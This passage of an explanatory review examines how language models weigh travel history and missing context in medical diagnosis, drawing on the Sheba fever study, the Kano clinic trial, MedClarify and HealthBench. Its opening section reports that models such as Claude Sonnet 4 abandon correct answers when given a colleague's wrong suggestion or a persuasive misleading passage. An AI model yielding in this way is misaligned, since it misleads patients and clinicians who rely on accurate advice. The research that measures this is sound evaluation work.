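For the most damaging messages, GPT-4.1 wrote a passage supporting the second most likely option. The passage had to be medically accurate and not contradict the correct answer. The researchers presented it as extra context or as information they had found in a search. In other messages, they said that a senior clinician preferred a wrong option, or just asked the model to check its work.

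| Model | First answer correct | After a colleague's wrong suggestion (average) | After the passage, presented as extra context | After the passage, presented as a search result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.2% | 48.6% | 29.9% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5% | 89.5% | 49.0% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.5% | 87.0% | 35.9% | 32.5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 84.7% | 69.1% | 37.2% | 27.6% |
| MedGemma 4B | 64.2% | 54.2% | 20.7% | 24.4% |

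The third column averages several kinds of suggestion, including colleagues' views and the output of an automatic answer checker. Claude's 13.5% is well below the 25% it would get by guessing among four options, so the passage must have drawn it towards a particular wrong answer.

These losses are much larger than those from misleading hints in the first message. Such hints, which included a recent case or the patient's own guess, lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by less than half a point on average and Claude's by about two points. Manczak and colleagues conclude that models resist misleading context much better at the start of a conversation than later.

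The comparison is imperfect because the researchers never put the long passages in the first message. The passages may reduce accuracy more because they are more persuasive, not because they come later. GPT-4.1 and the larger MedGemma lost more accuracy as the passages grew longer. The wrong suggestions are a better comparison because both settings included them, although in different words. Claude lost about 2 points when the suggestion came first and 43 when it came second, while GPT-4.1 lost little either way.

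Conversation alone does not seem to be the cause. Most of the neutral requests to reconsider had little effect, although Claude's accuracy fell to 69.6% when the researchers asked it to remove any assumptions that went beyond the question. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* supports this conclusion with the same exam questions. In its simulated consultations, six models' accuracy changed little when the patient was unbiased but fell markedly when the patient's thinking was biased.

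The worry for a traveller is that a model may give a general article about malaria as much weight as a trip to a malarial area. MedQA-Followup can't test this because it doesn't compare misleading passages with new facts that should change the diagnosis. It also tested models from spring 2025 and ran Claude without its reasoning mode.

### Details that should not matter at all

A trip to Nigeria, unlike most hobbies, is relevant to diagnosing a fever, but it should not settle the diagnosis. Subedi (2025), in *The Reliability of LLMs for Medical Diagnosis*, tested ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 52 invented cases, mostly common conditions such as heart attacks, asthma and wrist fractures. Changing the patient's country, race, age or gender, or rewording the case slightly, never changed either model's diagnosis.

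That is what we would hope for with a broken wrist or a heart attack. A country name did change the answers in the kidney study, but Munira and Kabir had withheld the tests that define the disease. Subedi's cases could include heart tracings, blood results and scans, which left the models with much less to guess.

Subedi then added irrelevant details to ten cases. An illustrative example describes a woman with signs of a heart attack who collects vintage teacups, worries about missing her yoga class and believes that a retreat in Sedona has cleared her chakras. Gemini changed its diagnosis in four of the ten cases and ChatGPT in three. Each model had only one attempt per case, so a difference of one case between them means nothing. But three or four changes out of ten are surprising for models that had just been so consistent.

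Some of those changes may have had a medical reason. In the teacup example, the edited version replaces the patient's history of high blood fats, a risk factor for heart disease, with her opinion that cholesterol is a myth. If the real cases contained similar edits, those edits removed some medical information as well as adding details such as the teacups.

Another part of the study tested relevant context, but it used only nine variations of two original cases. ChatGPT's answers changed in 77.8% of the variations (apparently seven of the nine) and Gemini's in 55.6% (apparently five). The variations also altered symptoms and test results, so many of the changes were appropriate, and the percentages are almost no help in measuring the effect of a trip or a place.

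Relevant background can also distract from stronger evidence. *Possible Explanations for Diagnostic Errors After Adding Clinical Text* lists 13 cases in which a correct diagnosis from a medical image became incorrect after the written history was added. In one, the history of an elderly patient with a weakened immune system, a fever and confusion suggested listeriosis, a food-borne infection, but the image was characteristic of nocardiosis, another bacterial infection. The list includes only failures, so it doesn't show how often the history helped.

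*Counterfactual Cultural Cues Reduce Medical QA Accuracy in LLMs* (2026) separates labels such as ethnicity and religion from details of the case history such as fasting for Ramadan. The distinction is useful because a fast can affect blood sugar or the timing of medicines, while a label alone may give little information about the illness. In 2025, MIT News described experiments in which non-clinical changes to patients' messages, including changes in writing style, altered the models' advice, sometimes leading them to tell people with serious conditions to look after themselves. In follow-up work by the same researchers, those changes did not affect the accuracy of human clinicians.

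## Tests on real patients: returning travellers and clinic visits

Researchers invented most of the patients in these experiments and chose which details to include. Real patients' records contain whichever symptoms, exposures and blood results a busy doctor wrote down. At a hospital in Israel, researchers gave ChatGPT the records of travellers who had returned with a fever. In Nigeria, where malaria is common, health workers asked an LLM for advice while seeing patients.

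### Feverish travellers at an Israeli hospital

In September 2024, researchers at Sheba Medical Center, near Tel Aviv, tested GPT-4o on the cases of 114 adults admitted there with a fever between 2009 and 2024. They published the results in 2025. All the patients had recently returned from abroad, more than half of them from Africa, and all had laboratory-confirmed infections. Malaria was the most common (48 patients), followed by dengue (19), influenza (8) and leptospirosis (7).

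For each patient, the researchers filled in the same form with what the emergency department knew when the patient arrived. It covered medical history, itinerary, reason for travel, vaccinations, malaria tablets, activities, exposures, symptoms and blood results. They added a year to every patient's age to make it harder for the model to match a case to a published report. Then they asked the model for the most likely diagnosis, the three most likely diagnoses and all the tests needed to confirm or rule out the relevant diseases.

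| Result | All 114 patients | 48 with malaria | 19 with dengue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 78 (68%) | 43 (90%) | 16 (84%) |
| Correct disease in the top three | 89 (78%) | 47 (98%) | 18 (95%) |
| Recommended a test that could confirm the disease | 94 (82%) | 48 (100%) | 18 (95%) |

These scores are good, but a few diseases account for most of the patients. A program that answered "malaria, dengue or influenza" every time would have included the right disease for 75 of the 114 patients, or 66%. GPT-4o's top three diagnoses did 12 percentage points better.

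No doctors answered the same cases. When planning the size of the study, the researchers assumed that an expert in tropical medicine would include the right disease in their top three diagnoses 75% of the time.

### What the malaria figures measure

GPT-4o ranked malaria first for 43 of the 48 malaria patients and second for four. It left malaria out of its top three for the remaining patient but still recommended a malaria test. If that recommendation counts as catching the case, GPT-4o caught all 48. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the share of cases it catches runs from 93% to 100%.

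The researchers also report a specificity of 94%, meaning GPT-4o did not suspect malaria in 62 of the 66 patients without it. The four patients it wrongly suspected of having malaria had travelled to Tanzania, Ethiopia and India.

The 100% sensitivity and the 94% specificity probably come from different ways of counting. The researchers report the same specificity, 62 out of 66, whether they count only the LLM's first answers or also its recommended tests. But if recommending a malaria test counts as a success when the patient has malaria, it should count as a false alarm when the patient doesn't. An LLM asked for every relevant test for a feverish traveller would surely have suggested a malaria test for more than four of those 66 people. The 94% seems to describe only the first answers, which identified 90% of malaria cases.

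A lower specificity for recommended tests would be acceptable, because the CDC wants doctors to test every feverish traveller who has been to a malarial area. A model that recommended the test for only 52 of these 114 patients would probably leave out many who needed it. But the researchers conclude that GPT-4o is more specific than the malaria program MALrisk, which flagged 28% of patients without the disease. If GPT-4o's 94% specificity comes from its first answers, that conclusion does not hold for the version of GPT-4o that missed nobody.

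The blood results must have helped too, since a low platelet count is good evidence of malaria. Someone who types symptoms into a chatbot at home would not have these results.

### Influenza after a trip

GPT-4o did much worse on infections that people can catch anywhere. Even when recommending the right test counted as a correct answer, it succeeded for only 5 of the 21 patients with such an infection, compared with 89 of the other 93. It missed six of the eight influenza cases and all seven cases of cytomegalovirus or glandular fever, both common viral illnesses.

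The researchers think the model narrowed its differential diagnosis to travel medicine. The form may have encouraged this, because every case included an itinerary and a list of exposures abroad. For most of these infections, the researchers could not tell whether patients had caught them before, during or after the trip.

The overall score therefore depends heavily on which patients a hospital sees. Only 18% of the Sheba patients had a worldwide infection, whereas Van Dessel and colleagues attribute most fevers after travel to infections that also occur at home. If half of a clinic's feverish travellers had a worldwide infection, and GPT-4o did as well on each group as it did at Sheba, its success rate counting recommended tests would be 60% instead of 82%. This is a rough estimate, since people hospitalised for influenza may have unusual symptoms.

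Missing influenza usually does little harm, but three of the 20 patients whose diagnosis GPT-4o missed altogether needed antibiotics immediately. Two had typhoid, and one had gonorrhoea that had spread through the body.

### A bat cave in Guatemala

One patient had walked through a cave full of bats in Guatemala. GPT-4o's first answer was histoplasmosis, which people can catch by breathing in a fungus that grows in bat droppings. The patient actually had leptospirosis, which the model ranked second. The model also tended to suggest a sexually transmitted disease if a patient reported unprotected sex, and malaria if a patient had not taken antimalarial tablets properly, even when the symptoms fit poorly.

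The researchers re-entered these cases a few weeks later without the exposure, and the misleading diagnoses disappeared from the list. This small deletion experiment on real patients suggests the same pull towards a lure diagnosis that Nadkarni and Omar measured under controlled conditions. It is less precise than theirs because the researchers do not report how many cases they repeated or whether the correct disease then moved to the top.

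Histoplasmosis was a reasonable suggestion for this patient, though it was wrong. A doctor who heard about the cave might have ranked it first too, and testing for both diseases would have shown which one the patient had. Hiding such exposures from the model would be a poor remedy. Another Sheba patient did have histoplasmosis, and GPT-4o ranked it first. If that patient had also mentioned a cave, deleting that detail might have led the model to a wrong answer.

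*Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) describes a clearer mistake by a model on an exam question. In the question, a 20-year-old has a fever, swollen lymph nodes, an enlarged spleen and too few blood cells of every kind after "a trip to the tropics". The model chose dengue. It rejected acute leukaemia partly because leukaemia "does not explain the travel history", but a diagnosis only has to explain the symptoms, and people with leukaemia also travel. The researchers judged that the model had given the trip too much weight.

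### The travellers the study left out

Every Sheba patient was a known traveller whose record described the trip. The researchers excluded anyone whose record lacked the necessary information, so a study like this could not have included the woman with malaria whose first British hospital recorded no travel history. The results show how GPT-4o performs after someone has asked about travel, but not what it would diagnose if nobody had asked, or whether it would ask.

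The sample is narrow in other ways. The researchers excluded 122 of the 236 feverish travellers they found, including tourists, asylum seekers and immigrants. Only three of the remaining 114 had travelled to visit friends and relatives, the reason for travel in most British malaria cases. A 30-day limit also excluded infections that appear long after a trip, such as many cases of vivax malaria.

Even a complete record can give the model hints, because the exposures it lists may partly reflect a diagnosis the doctor had already considered. A doctor who suspects leptospirosis, for example, will ask about swimming in rivers and write down the answer. The researchers reduced this problem by using only information from the first assessment, but a good emergency doctor forms suspicions within minutes, so those early notes may still reflect them.

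Researchers could run a more useful experiment on the same 114 records by deleting the trip from each one and checking whether the model asks about travel. Its score on influenza might well improve, but its score on malaria would probably fall sharply unless it asked.

### Other programs and newer models

Gandhi and colleagues searched for studies of any kind of AI that assesses fever in returning travellers. Of 1,335 articles published up to 7 February 2025, only three qualified, and none tested an LLM. The three studies, which do not include the Sheba study, covered GIDEON, MALrisk and a program that distinguishes infections using measurements of immune proteins in the blood. The third program performed well, but hospitals do not routinely measure many of those proteins.

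None of the three studies tested its program in everyday care. Gandhi and colleagues describe the role of LLMs here as "untested". The Sheba study partly tests that role, though it also used old records instead of patients whom doctors were still treating. GPT-4o's higher score (78% in the top three, against GIDEON's 64% in the top five) is only weak evidence that it is better, because the two programs had different patients.

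Research on newer models has mostly looked at infectious diseases in general. *Evaluation of four large language models on complex, infectious disease case scenarios* (Pradhan, Waxse and colleagues, 2026) used difficult cases. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Infectious Disease Decision-Making* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 with three doctors in training in China. The comparison used 250 practice questions for a Chinese specialist exam and ten cases based on real patients.

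On 207 simpler questions, the models scored between 87% and 92% and the doctors 88%. On 43 complex ones, the doctors scored 76.5% and the models between 54.5% and 66.5%, though this gap was not statistically significant. Senior doctors rated all four models highly on the ten real cases. Their ratings did not differ significantly between models, but ten cases would reveal only a very large difference.

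The mistakes may be related to place. Tuberculosis accounted for about two thirds of the errors that ChatGPT-5, Gemini and Grok made on the simpler questions, compared with 44% for DeepSeek, a Chinese model. Wu and colleagues suggest that the Western models' training texts covered tuberculosis less because it is less common in the West. However, the Chinese doctors got 12 tuberculosis questions wrong, not many fewer than the Western models, which got 14 to 17 wrong. DeepSeek got only seven wrong, but it answered in Chinese while the other models worked in English. Its advantage could come from the language or from the exam's reliance on Chinese practice.

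### LLM advice at two clinics in Kano

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested an LLM during 660 visits to two private clinics in Kano, northern Nigeria, between January and May 2025. One of 21 health workers with three-year diplomas examined each patient, wrote a plan with diagnoses, tests and prescriptions, sent the notes to the LLM and revised the plan after reading its feedback.

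A doctor then independently saw and treated the same patient, so bad advice from the LLM could not harm anyone. Afterwards, the doctor rated the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. In the early weeks, a software error caused the original plan to always appear first, so the researchers used only the ratings from later visits.

The health workers changed their tests on 33% of visits, their diagnoses on 41% and their prescriptions on 54%. They reported that the LLM helped them provide better care on 95% of visits. The doctors saw much less benefit. They thought that 43% of plans missed a diagnosis both before and after the advice. The share of plans that lacked a needed medicine fell from 38% to 36%. Tests that the doctors considered useless rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

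Abaluck and colleagues used another model, GPT-5, to compare each of the LLM's suggestions with the doctor's own plan. The LLM suggested almost four changes per patient. Of these, 53% would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the doctor's and 35% would have moved it further away. The health workers followed about a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those brought their plans closer to the doctor's, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the helpful ones.

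### Which malaria tests the advice removed

A doctor's plan can also be wrong, so the researchers wanted laboratory results as well. They offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infections and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms whom the doctor had not already tested. This table compares the results with the tests in each plan:

| | Malaria | Urinary tract infection | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
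| Patients who had it | 15 | 15 | 49 |
| Of these, health workers planned to test | 13 | 2 | 4 |
| After the LLM's advice | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| The doctors planned to test | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Patients without it whom health workers planned to test | 300 | 25 | 37 |
| After the LLM's advice | 278 | 38 | 60 |
| The doctors planned to test | 129 | 11 | 16 |

The advice made health workers plan fewer malaria tests and more of the other two, and almost all the tests they dropped or added were for patients without the disease being tested for. According to the paper's text, the advice removed 30 negative malaria tests and one positive. But the paper's detailed results suggest a net fall of 30 tests: 22 for patients without malaria, one for a patient who had it and seven for patients with no result.

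The group "without malaria" may also include a few people who had it. The researchers counted 193 people as free of malaria without testing them, because they reported no fever in the past 24 hours and the doctor had not ordered a test. Malaria fevers come and go, so a day without fever does not rule out infection.

For the patient with malaria, the LLM told the health worker to make sure the malaria test was positive before starting treatment. The health worker mistakenly deleted the test from the plan but kept the malaria drugs.

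Dropping malaria tests could be a sensible response to a low base rate, since the trial took place in the dry season and only 2.6% of the patients whose status was known had malaria. But the LLM's instructions gave the clinic's location as Kano and included the clinic's rule to suggest a malaria test only if nothing else, such as a respiratory infection, explained the fever. The fall in testing may therefore reflect that rule rather than the model's knowledge of malaria in Kano. Running the same notes with the city but without the rule would show how much each contributed.

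The rule is nearly the reverse of the CDC's advice for travellers. A tourist who returned to London from Kano with a fever and a cough should have a malaria test, but a local resident with the same symptoms would not get one under the clinic's rule. Some difference is reasonable because adults who grew up with malaria usually have some immunity and the clinics were trying to prevent overuse of malaria drugs. This argument is much weaker for small children.

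Testing less also meant missing more cases. The doctors would have missed six of the 15 malaria cases and the health workers only two, though Abaluck and colleagues call the doctors more efficient. The doctors ordered fewer than half as many malaria tests as the health workers had originally planned. The health workers' 175 extra tests would have found four more cases, or about one for every 44 tests. By the calculation used earlier for travellers, those tests were worthwhile if missing a case is at least 44 times as bad as doing a test.

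More patients have malaria in the rainy season, so the same rule would probably miss more cases. The LLM's standard instructions include the city but not the season, although a base rate for Kano can be badly wrong without the month.

### Why the reviewers and the on-site doctors disagreed

Three senior doctors from a university and a teaching hospital in Kano also judged the plans for 59 of the visits, using only the written records. They liked the LLM's advice much more than the on-site doctors did. They found errors in 63% of the original plans and 48% of those revised after the advice. For the same visits, the on-site doctors found errors in 93% of the original plans and 90% of the revised ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

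The researchers had chosen these visits because the on-site doctor considered the original plan especially harmful or saw a large difference between the two versions. The result therefore shows a disagreement about difficult cases and does not measure how much the advice would help an average patient.

Much of the disagreement seems to be about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The LLM prompted health workers to do more about it, and the reviewers expected this to prevent more harm than the on-site doctors expected. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the reviewers, who had more training, may have known more about the long-term risks. Alternatively, the on-site doctors, who had met the patients, may have doubted that they would keep up the treatment or that it would help with the problem they came in with.

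Clinic policy may also have contributed. The LLM's instructions describe high blood pressure as a low priority unless the patient has signs of severe heart disease. If the on-site doctors followed the same policy, they would have given little credit for treating it. The LLM did not always follow this instruction. In the paper's example of its feedback, its first recommendation for a patient with a joint problem in her leg is to recheck her blood pressure, which was 163/107.

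Reviewing records can miss errors caused by gaps in the patient's travel or exposure history. If a health worker never asks about a recent stay in another region, the record will not mention one. The LLM may then give advice that fits the record, and a reviewer who reads the same record will probably approve it. A doctor who talks to the patient might learn about the trip.

Abaluck and colleagues measured part of the effect of incomplete notes by replacing each health worker's description of the patient with the doctor's and asking the LLM for advice again. They left the health worker's diagnosis and plan unchanged. Per 100 patients, suggestions about laboratory tests that agreed with the doctor's plan rose from 37 to 47, and those that moved away from it fell from 49 to 42. Suggestions about prescriptions hardly changed.

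Better notes therefore helped, but the LLM still made more than one suggestion per patient that moved the plan away from the doctor's. The doctors' notes may have had gaps too, but in both Kano and Israel someone with medical training had questioned the patient and written down the answers. People who describe their own illness to a chatbot may not know which facts matter.

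## Missing information: what it costs, what users leave out and what models ask

Researchers have estimated how much missing information lowers an LLM's accuracy by deleting facts from general medical cases, most of which are unrelated to travel.

### Which facts matter most in exam questions

Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, removed one kind of information at a time from two sets of multiple-choice questions. One was MedQA, the US licensing exam questions. The other was Medbullets, which has harder cases. GPT-4o rewrote the questions, and eight models answered them: five commercial ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and three small open ones. This table ranks the six kinds of information by how much accuracy fell without them:

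| Information removed | Examples | Rank on MedQA | Rank on Medbullets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical examination | What the doctor finds | 1–2 | 3 |
| Test results | Blood tests, scans | 1–2 | 4 |
| History taking | Main complaint, when symptoms began | 3–4 | 1 |
| Past history | Past illnesses, family history, drug use | 3–4 | 5 |
| Demographics | Age, sex, race, occupation | 5–6 | 2 |
| Other | Who came with the patient | 5–6 | 6 |

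The models depended most on examination findings and test results for the easier questions, and on the patient's account of the illness for the harder ones. Lim and colleagues plot the losses on charts and describe only their order in the text. The order varied between models, and some did better with a category missing. Gemini, for example, improved on Medbullets questions about treatment without the demographics.

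*MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on 469 cases from MedQA, another question set called MediQ, and the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s image quiz, with text in place of the images. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, had to name the disease without any answer options. Hiding the laboratory results lowered its accuracy by 19.8 percentage points, hiding the imaging results by 16.6, hiding the symptoms by 7.2 and hiding the physical examination by 7.1.

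The other two categories were past medical history and social history, which is where doctors usually record travel. The paper's text lists the losses in order and leaves these two out, so they were apparently smaller. One possible reason is that many cases had no social history to hide. Outside MedQA, only 103 of the 299 cases included one. But only 100 of the 299 included imaging, and hiding that was still costly, so scarcity can't be the whole explanation. (The paper counts all six kinds of information in every MedQA case, which is hard to believe of exam questions.)

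### Why a trip looks unimportant in these tests

A ranking like this can mislead, because the patient's history is often the reason a test was ordered. Suppose an exam question describes a trip to Ghana and a blood smear full of malaria parasites. Deleting the trip wouldn't change the diagnosis, since the smear alone shows malaria. In a clinic, though, the doctor may have ordered the smear only after hearing about the trip. Otherwise, the doctor might have sent the patient home, as happened to the woman back from Cameroon.

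Averages also hide the effect if few cases depend on a trip, as in the San Francisco example. Few of the MedClarify cases may depend on one, because Wong and colleagues drew them from eight specialties that include cardiology and neurology but not infectious disease. On the tropical cases of TRINDs, by contrast, Gemini Ultra scored about 15 points lower when it was given only the symptoms.

Multiple-choice questions give a further hint, because listing "malaria" as an option can prompt the model to consider it even when the question doesn't mention the trip. Someone who describes a fever to a chatbot doesn't provide a list of possible diagnoses.

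### Removing the strongest clues first

A category such as "past history" contains both vital and trivial facts. Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026), in *CLExEval*, instead had doctors and senior medical interns rank the clues in each case and removed the most important ones first. They used 40 published cases of rare diseases and two models: GPT-4o-mini, a small general model, and HuatuoGPT-o1, a small medical one. The paper gives accuracy for the first and last versions below. The rows in between follow from its totals of wrong answers and the percentages it reports for each version:

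| Version of the case | GPT-4o-mini | HuatuoGPT-o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 95.0% | 77.5% |
| Name of the disease removed | 65.0% | 60.0% |
| Strongest clue also removed | 62.5% | 47.5% |
| Two strongest clues removed | 30.0% | 42.5% |
| Most other distinctive details removed or made vague | 32.5% | 22.5% |

Ajmal M. and colleagues describe GPT-4o-mini's fall from 95.0% to 32.5% as sensitivity to missing information. But the full text could name the diagnosis, and deleting that name caused nearly half of the fall, so 65% is a fairer starting point for measuring the effect of missing information.

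From there, GPT-4o-mini got just one fewer of the 40 cases right when the strongest clue was removed, and another 13 fewer when the second was removed too. This suggests the clues overlapped, so either one was often enough. Leaving out a trip could likewise have little effect on the diagnosis if the case also contains a telling rash or blood result. However, HuatuoGPT-o1 shows a different pattern, and 40 cases are too few to say which is typical. As in TRINDs, the answer counted as correct also stayed the same after the clues for it were removed, so some of the "wrong" answers may have been reasonable.

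The writing gave readers little sign that a diagnosis might be wrong. On the vaguest versions, experts scored GPT-4o-mini's communication at 0.88 out of 1, but its diagnostic precision was only 0.45. A patient who left out something important would probably have received a wrong answer that was written clearly and confidently.

In 68.6% of its wrong answers, GPT-4o-mini mentioned the correct diagnosis in its written reasoning before choosing another. This is less surprising given that the prompt told it to consider three to five diseases. Still, a user who saw the whole list would have seen the right disease more often than one who saw only the final answer.

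### Cases written with hindsight

The author of an exam case knows the diagnosis and chooses the details accordingly. Tests that researchers build from hospital records can have the same problem, because doctors write discharge summaries after they have found the answer. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, measured how much easier this makes the diagnosis. They prepared four descriptions of each of 1,053 emergency patients at a US hospital and asked four open models to choose among 50 groups of diseases:

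| What the models read | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sex and main complaint | 25.2% |
| Sex, main complaint, vital signs, allergies, past illnesses and family history | 25.4% |
| A summary like those in existing benchmarks | 39.7% |
| The history from the discharge summary | 45.3% |

Accuracy was 14.2 points higher with the benchmark-style summary than with the facts recorded on arrival, and 19.8 points higher with the discharge history. In a second group of 1,091 patients, the gains were 11.1 and 18.1 points. Deleting the names of diseases did not shrink the gap, because other words also suggest the diagnosis. For example, "melena", a doctor's word for black stools, suggests bleeding in the gut.

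The arrival records contain no account of the current illness in the patient's own words, since the dataset has no notes from the emergency doctors. These gains are therefore an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, because some of the extra information in the summaries is what any doctor would have learned by asking. A recent trip, for example, would often come up. The audit can't show how much knowing about a trip helps, partly because de-identifying the social history may have removed places and occupations.

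Zhu and colleagues also tested six models that could order examinations before answering. These models scored 7.2 points higher with the benchmark-style summary than with the arrival record, but their ranking barely changed. Tests that use such summaries may therefore still be useful for choosing between models, even though the scores are too high to predict accuracy with real patients.

### What people left out in the Oxford trial

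In research led by the University of Oxford, Bean, Payne and colleagues studied what happens when ordinary people decide what to tell the model (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026). They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK, who each read one or two of ten invented medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants then named the conditions they had considered and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

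The researchers randomly assigned people to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would, usually an internet search. Each group provided 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models:

| Result | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
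| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

The participants did much worse than the models alone. With each of the three models, they named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

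Missing information explains only part of this. GPT-4o lost 29 points between reading the full case and talking to a participant, and at least another 31 between the conversation and the participant's final answer. The drop was also larger at the second step for the other two models. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and participants were not good at picking the correct ones.

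Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to see what went wrong. In 16, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant added symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, but in the other nine the participant apparently never added any. Thirty conversations are too few for a precise rate, but leaving out information was clearly common.

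Models also mishandled location. In one conversation, a model focused narrowly on the words "Saudi Arabia", although the country was not central to the scenario. This resembles the effect of a lure diagnosis. In another, the participant was in the UK, but their use of English gave the model very little indication of where they were. The model gave them part of a US phone number and also recommended calling Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number.

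The participants had the facts on the page. Real travellers would have to remember a trip and realise that it mattered, so they might omit facts more often. But people who are ill have more reason to be thorough than participants paid £2.25. The scenarios also covered common conditions, and the models date from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions, though Bean and colleagues doubt that higher test scores alone would help real users.

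They also repeated the experiment with LLMs playing the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real people did. Their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult. This is a reason for caution about MedClarify, which its developers tested only on simulated patients.

### How MedClarify chooses a question

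MedClarify is a program that makes an LLM ask questions before it gives a diagnosis. The LLM lists five possible diseases with a confidence score for each. It then writes questions that could distinguish the leading disease from each of the others, plus one question meant to uncover a disease not yet on the list. MedClarify selects one question, gets the answer and updates the scores with Bayes' rule. It stops after ten questions, or earlier if one disease's score is far enough ahead.

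To select the question, MedClarify estimates how much each one would reduce uncertainty. It measures uncertainty as entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the confidence in each disease. Entropy is zero if one disease is certain and highest if all are equally likely. For each question, the LLM draws up one list as if the patient had answered yes and another as if the answer were no. The information gain is the current entropy minus the average of the other two:

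IG = H(now) − [½ H(if yes) + ½ H(if no)]

This gain counts for 50% of the question's score, the difference between the diseases on the two lists for 35%, and the number of possibilities the answers keep open for 15%.

The formula treats yes and no as equally likely, which can make it undervalue a question about travel. The illustrative San Francisco patient has a 0.1% chance of malaria. If the only alternative is a virus, the entropy is 0.01, using logarithms to base 2. It falls to about zero if the answer is "no", but rises to 0.72 if the answer is "yes", because the chance of malaria is then 20%. The average is 0.36, so the gain is about −0.35, and asking about travel appears worse than not asking. Giving "yes" its true probability of 0.5% would make the gain positive, but only 0.008.

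Entropy does not include the harm of missing a disease, which made the travel question worth asking in the earlier calculation. A question that might reveal malaria therefore scores no higher than one that separates two harmless rashes equally well.

The rest of the score changes this only a little. MedClarify measures how different two diseases are by their chapters in the International Classification of Diseases, and malaria, dengue and influenza share a chapter. The 15% of the score given for keeping possibilities open would favour the travel question somewhat. MedClarify's confidence scores are also not true probabilities, so it might still ask about travel. But a program for feverish patients would do better to weigh each question by the harm it could prevent.

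### What the questions gained

Wong and colleagues tested MedClarify by hiding everything except the patient's demographics and main symptom. A second LLM played the patient and answered from the full record. The table gives Llama 3.3's accuracy, averaged over the three sets of cases:

| What the model had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Demographics and main symptom, no questions | 16.6% |
| The same, plus up to ten ordinary questions | 37.8% |
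| The same, plus up to ten MedClarify questions | 43.5% |
| The full case, no questions | 45.7% |

MedClarify raised accuracy by 26.9 points, removing about a third of the errors. (The paper's introduction says 48%, which does not fit these results.) Most of the gain came from asking questions at all, since ordinary questions raised accuracy by 21 points and MedClarify's method of choosing them added less than six. The method helped GPT-5.1, a stronger model, less, raising its accuracy on the MediQ cases from 48.1% with ordinary questions to 50.4%.

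Choosing questions well mattered more if only one thing was missing. When Wong and colleagues hid only the imaging results from the image quiz cases, ordinary questions recovered about one point and MedClarify's recovered 23.7. This is closer to a patient describing everything except a trip, although a missing scan may be easier to notice.

The simulated patient made the task easier than it would be with a real patient at home. It could report any test result in the record. In one published dialogue, MedClarify asks a man with a painful rash for the result of a specialised blood test, which few people at home could provide. The simulated patient also gave clear answers, which real patients often can't.

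Neither MedClarify nor the ordinary system asks about travel in the three dialogues the paper prints, though three examples are too few to show how often MedClarify asks such questions. They come closest in the case of a 27-year-old woman with pain in several joints, when both ask whether she has been in wooded or grassy areas, where she could have been exposed to ticks. MedClarify also asks about contact with schoolchildren and correctly diagnoses parvovirus, an infection that children often pass on. Chikungunya can cause similar joint pain, so a question about recent trips would have been reasonable too.

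### Whether HealthBench rewards asking

HealthBench, which OpenAI developed with 262 doctors from 60 countries, tests LLMs on 5,000 realistic health conversations. The doctors wrote criteria for each conversation, worth positive or negative points, and another LLM checks which ones a reply meets. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to a public version of the test, lists 594 conversations about seeking context and 1,097 about global health.

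According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), the context-seeking theme tests whether a model notices that important details are missing and asks for them, while the global health theme tests whether it adapts its advice to local diseases, resources and customs.

HealthBench's category for "context awareness" includes both responding to cues and seeking clarification, and these aims can conflict. If someone writes in Spanish about a fever, a model could assume they are in Mexico and adapt its advice, or it could ask where they are and where they have been. The criteria for that conversation determine which reply earns more points, and a total score does not show whether the model guessed or asked.

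The published results for individual themes are limited. OpenAI compared GPT-5 with its older models on a subset of HealthBench whose criteria doctors strongly agreed on. GPT-4o failed to adjust for the global health context 13.7% of the time, compared with 6.2% for o3 and 0.0% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. A model could achieve this large improvement by correctly inferring the country, without asking the user about it.

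In December 2025, Inspect Evals ran newer models on 250 of the HealthBench conversations. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.505 out of 1, GPT-5.1 0.502, Gemini 3 Pro 0.443 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.415. These scores cover all seven themes, and several more powerful models have come out since. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, which approved 47.9% of the answers that experts had marked as failures in the CLExEval study. Its errors may be a smaller problem here, because HealthBench gives the judge narrower questions and Inspect Evals found no significant difference between the three judges it compared.

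A total score can also hide a dangerous omission. In the guide's insulin example, the positive criteria total 22 points, and the largest is worth seven. If a fever case had the same points, with seven for asking about travel, a model that never asked could still score 68%.

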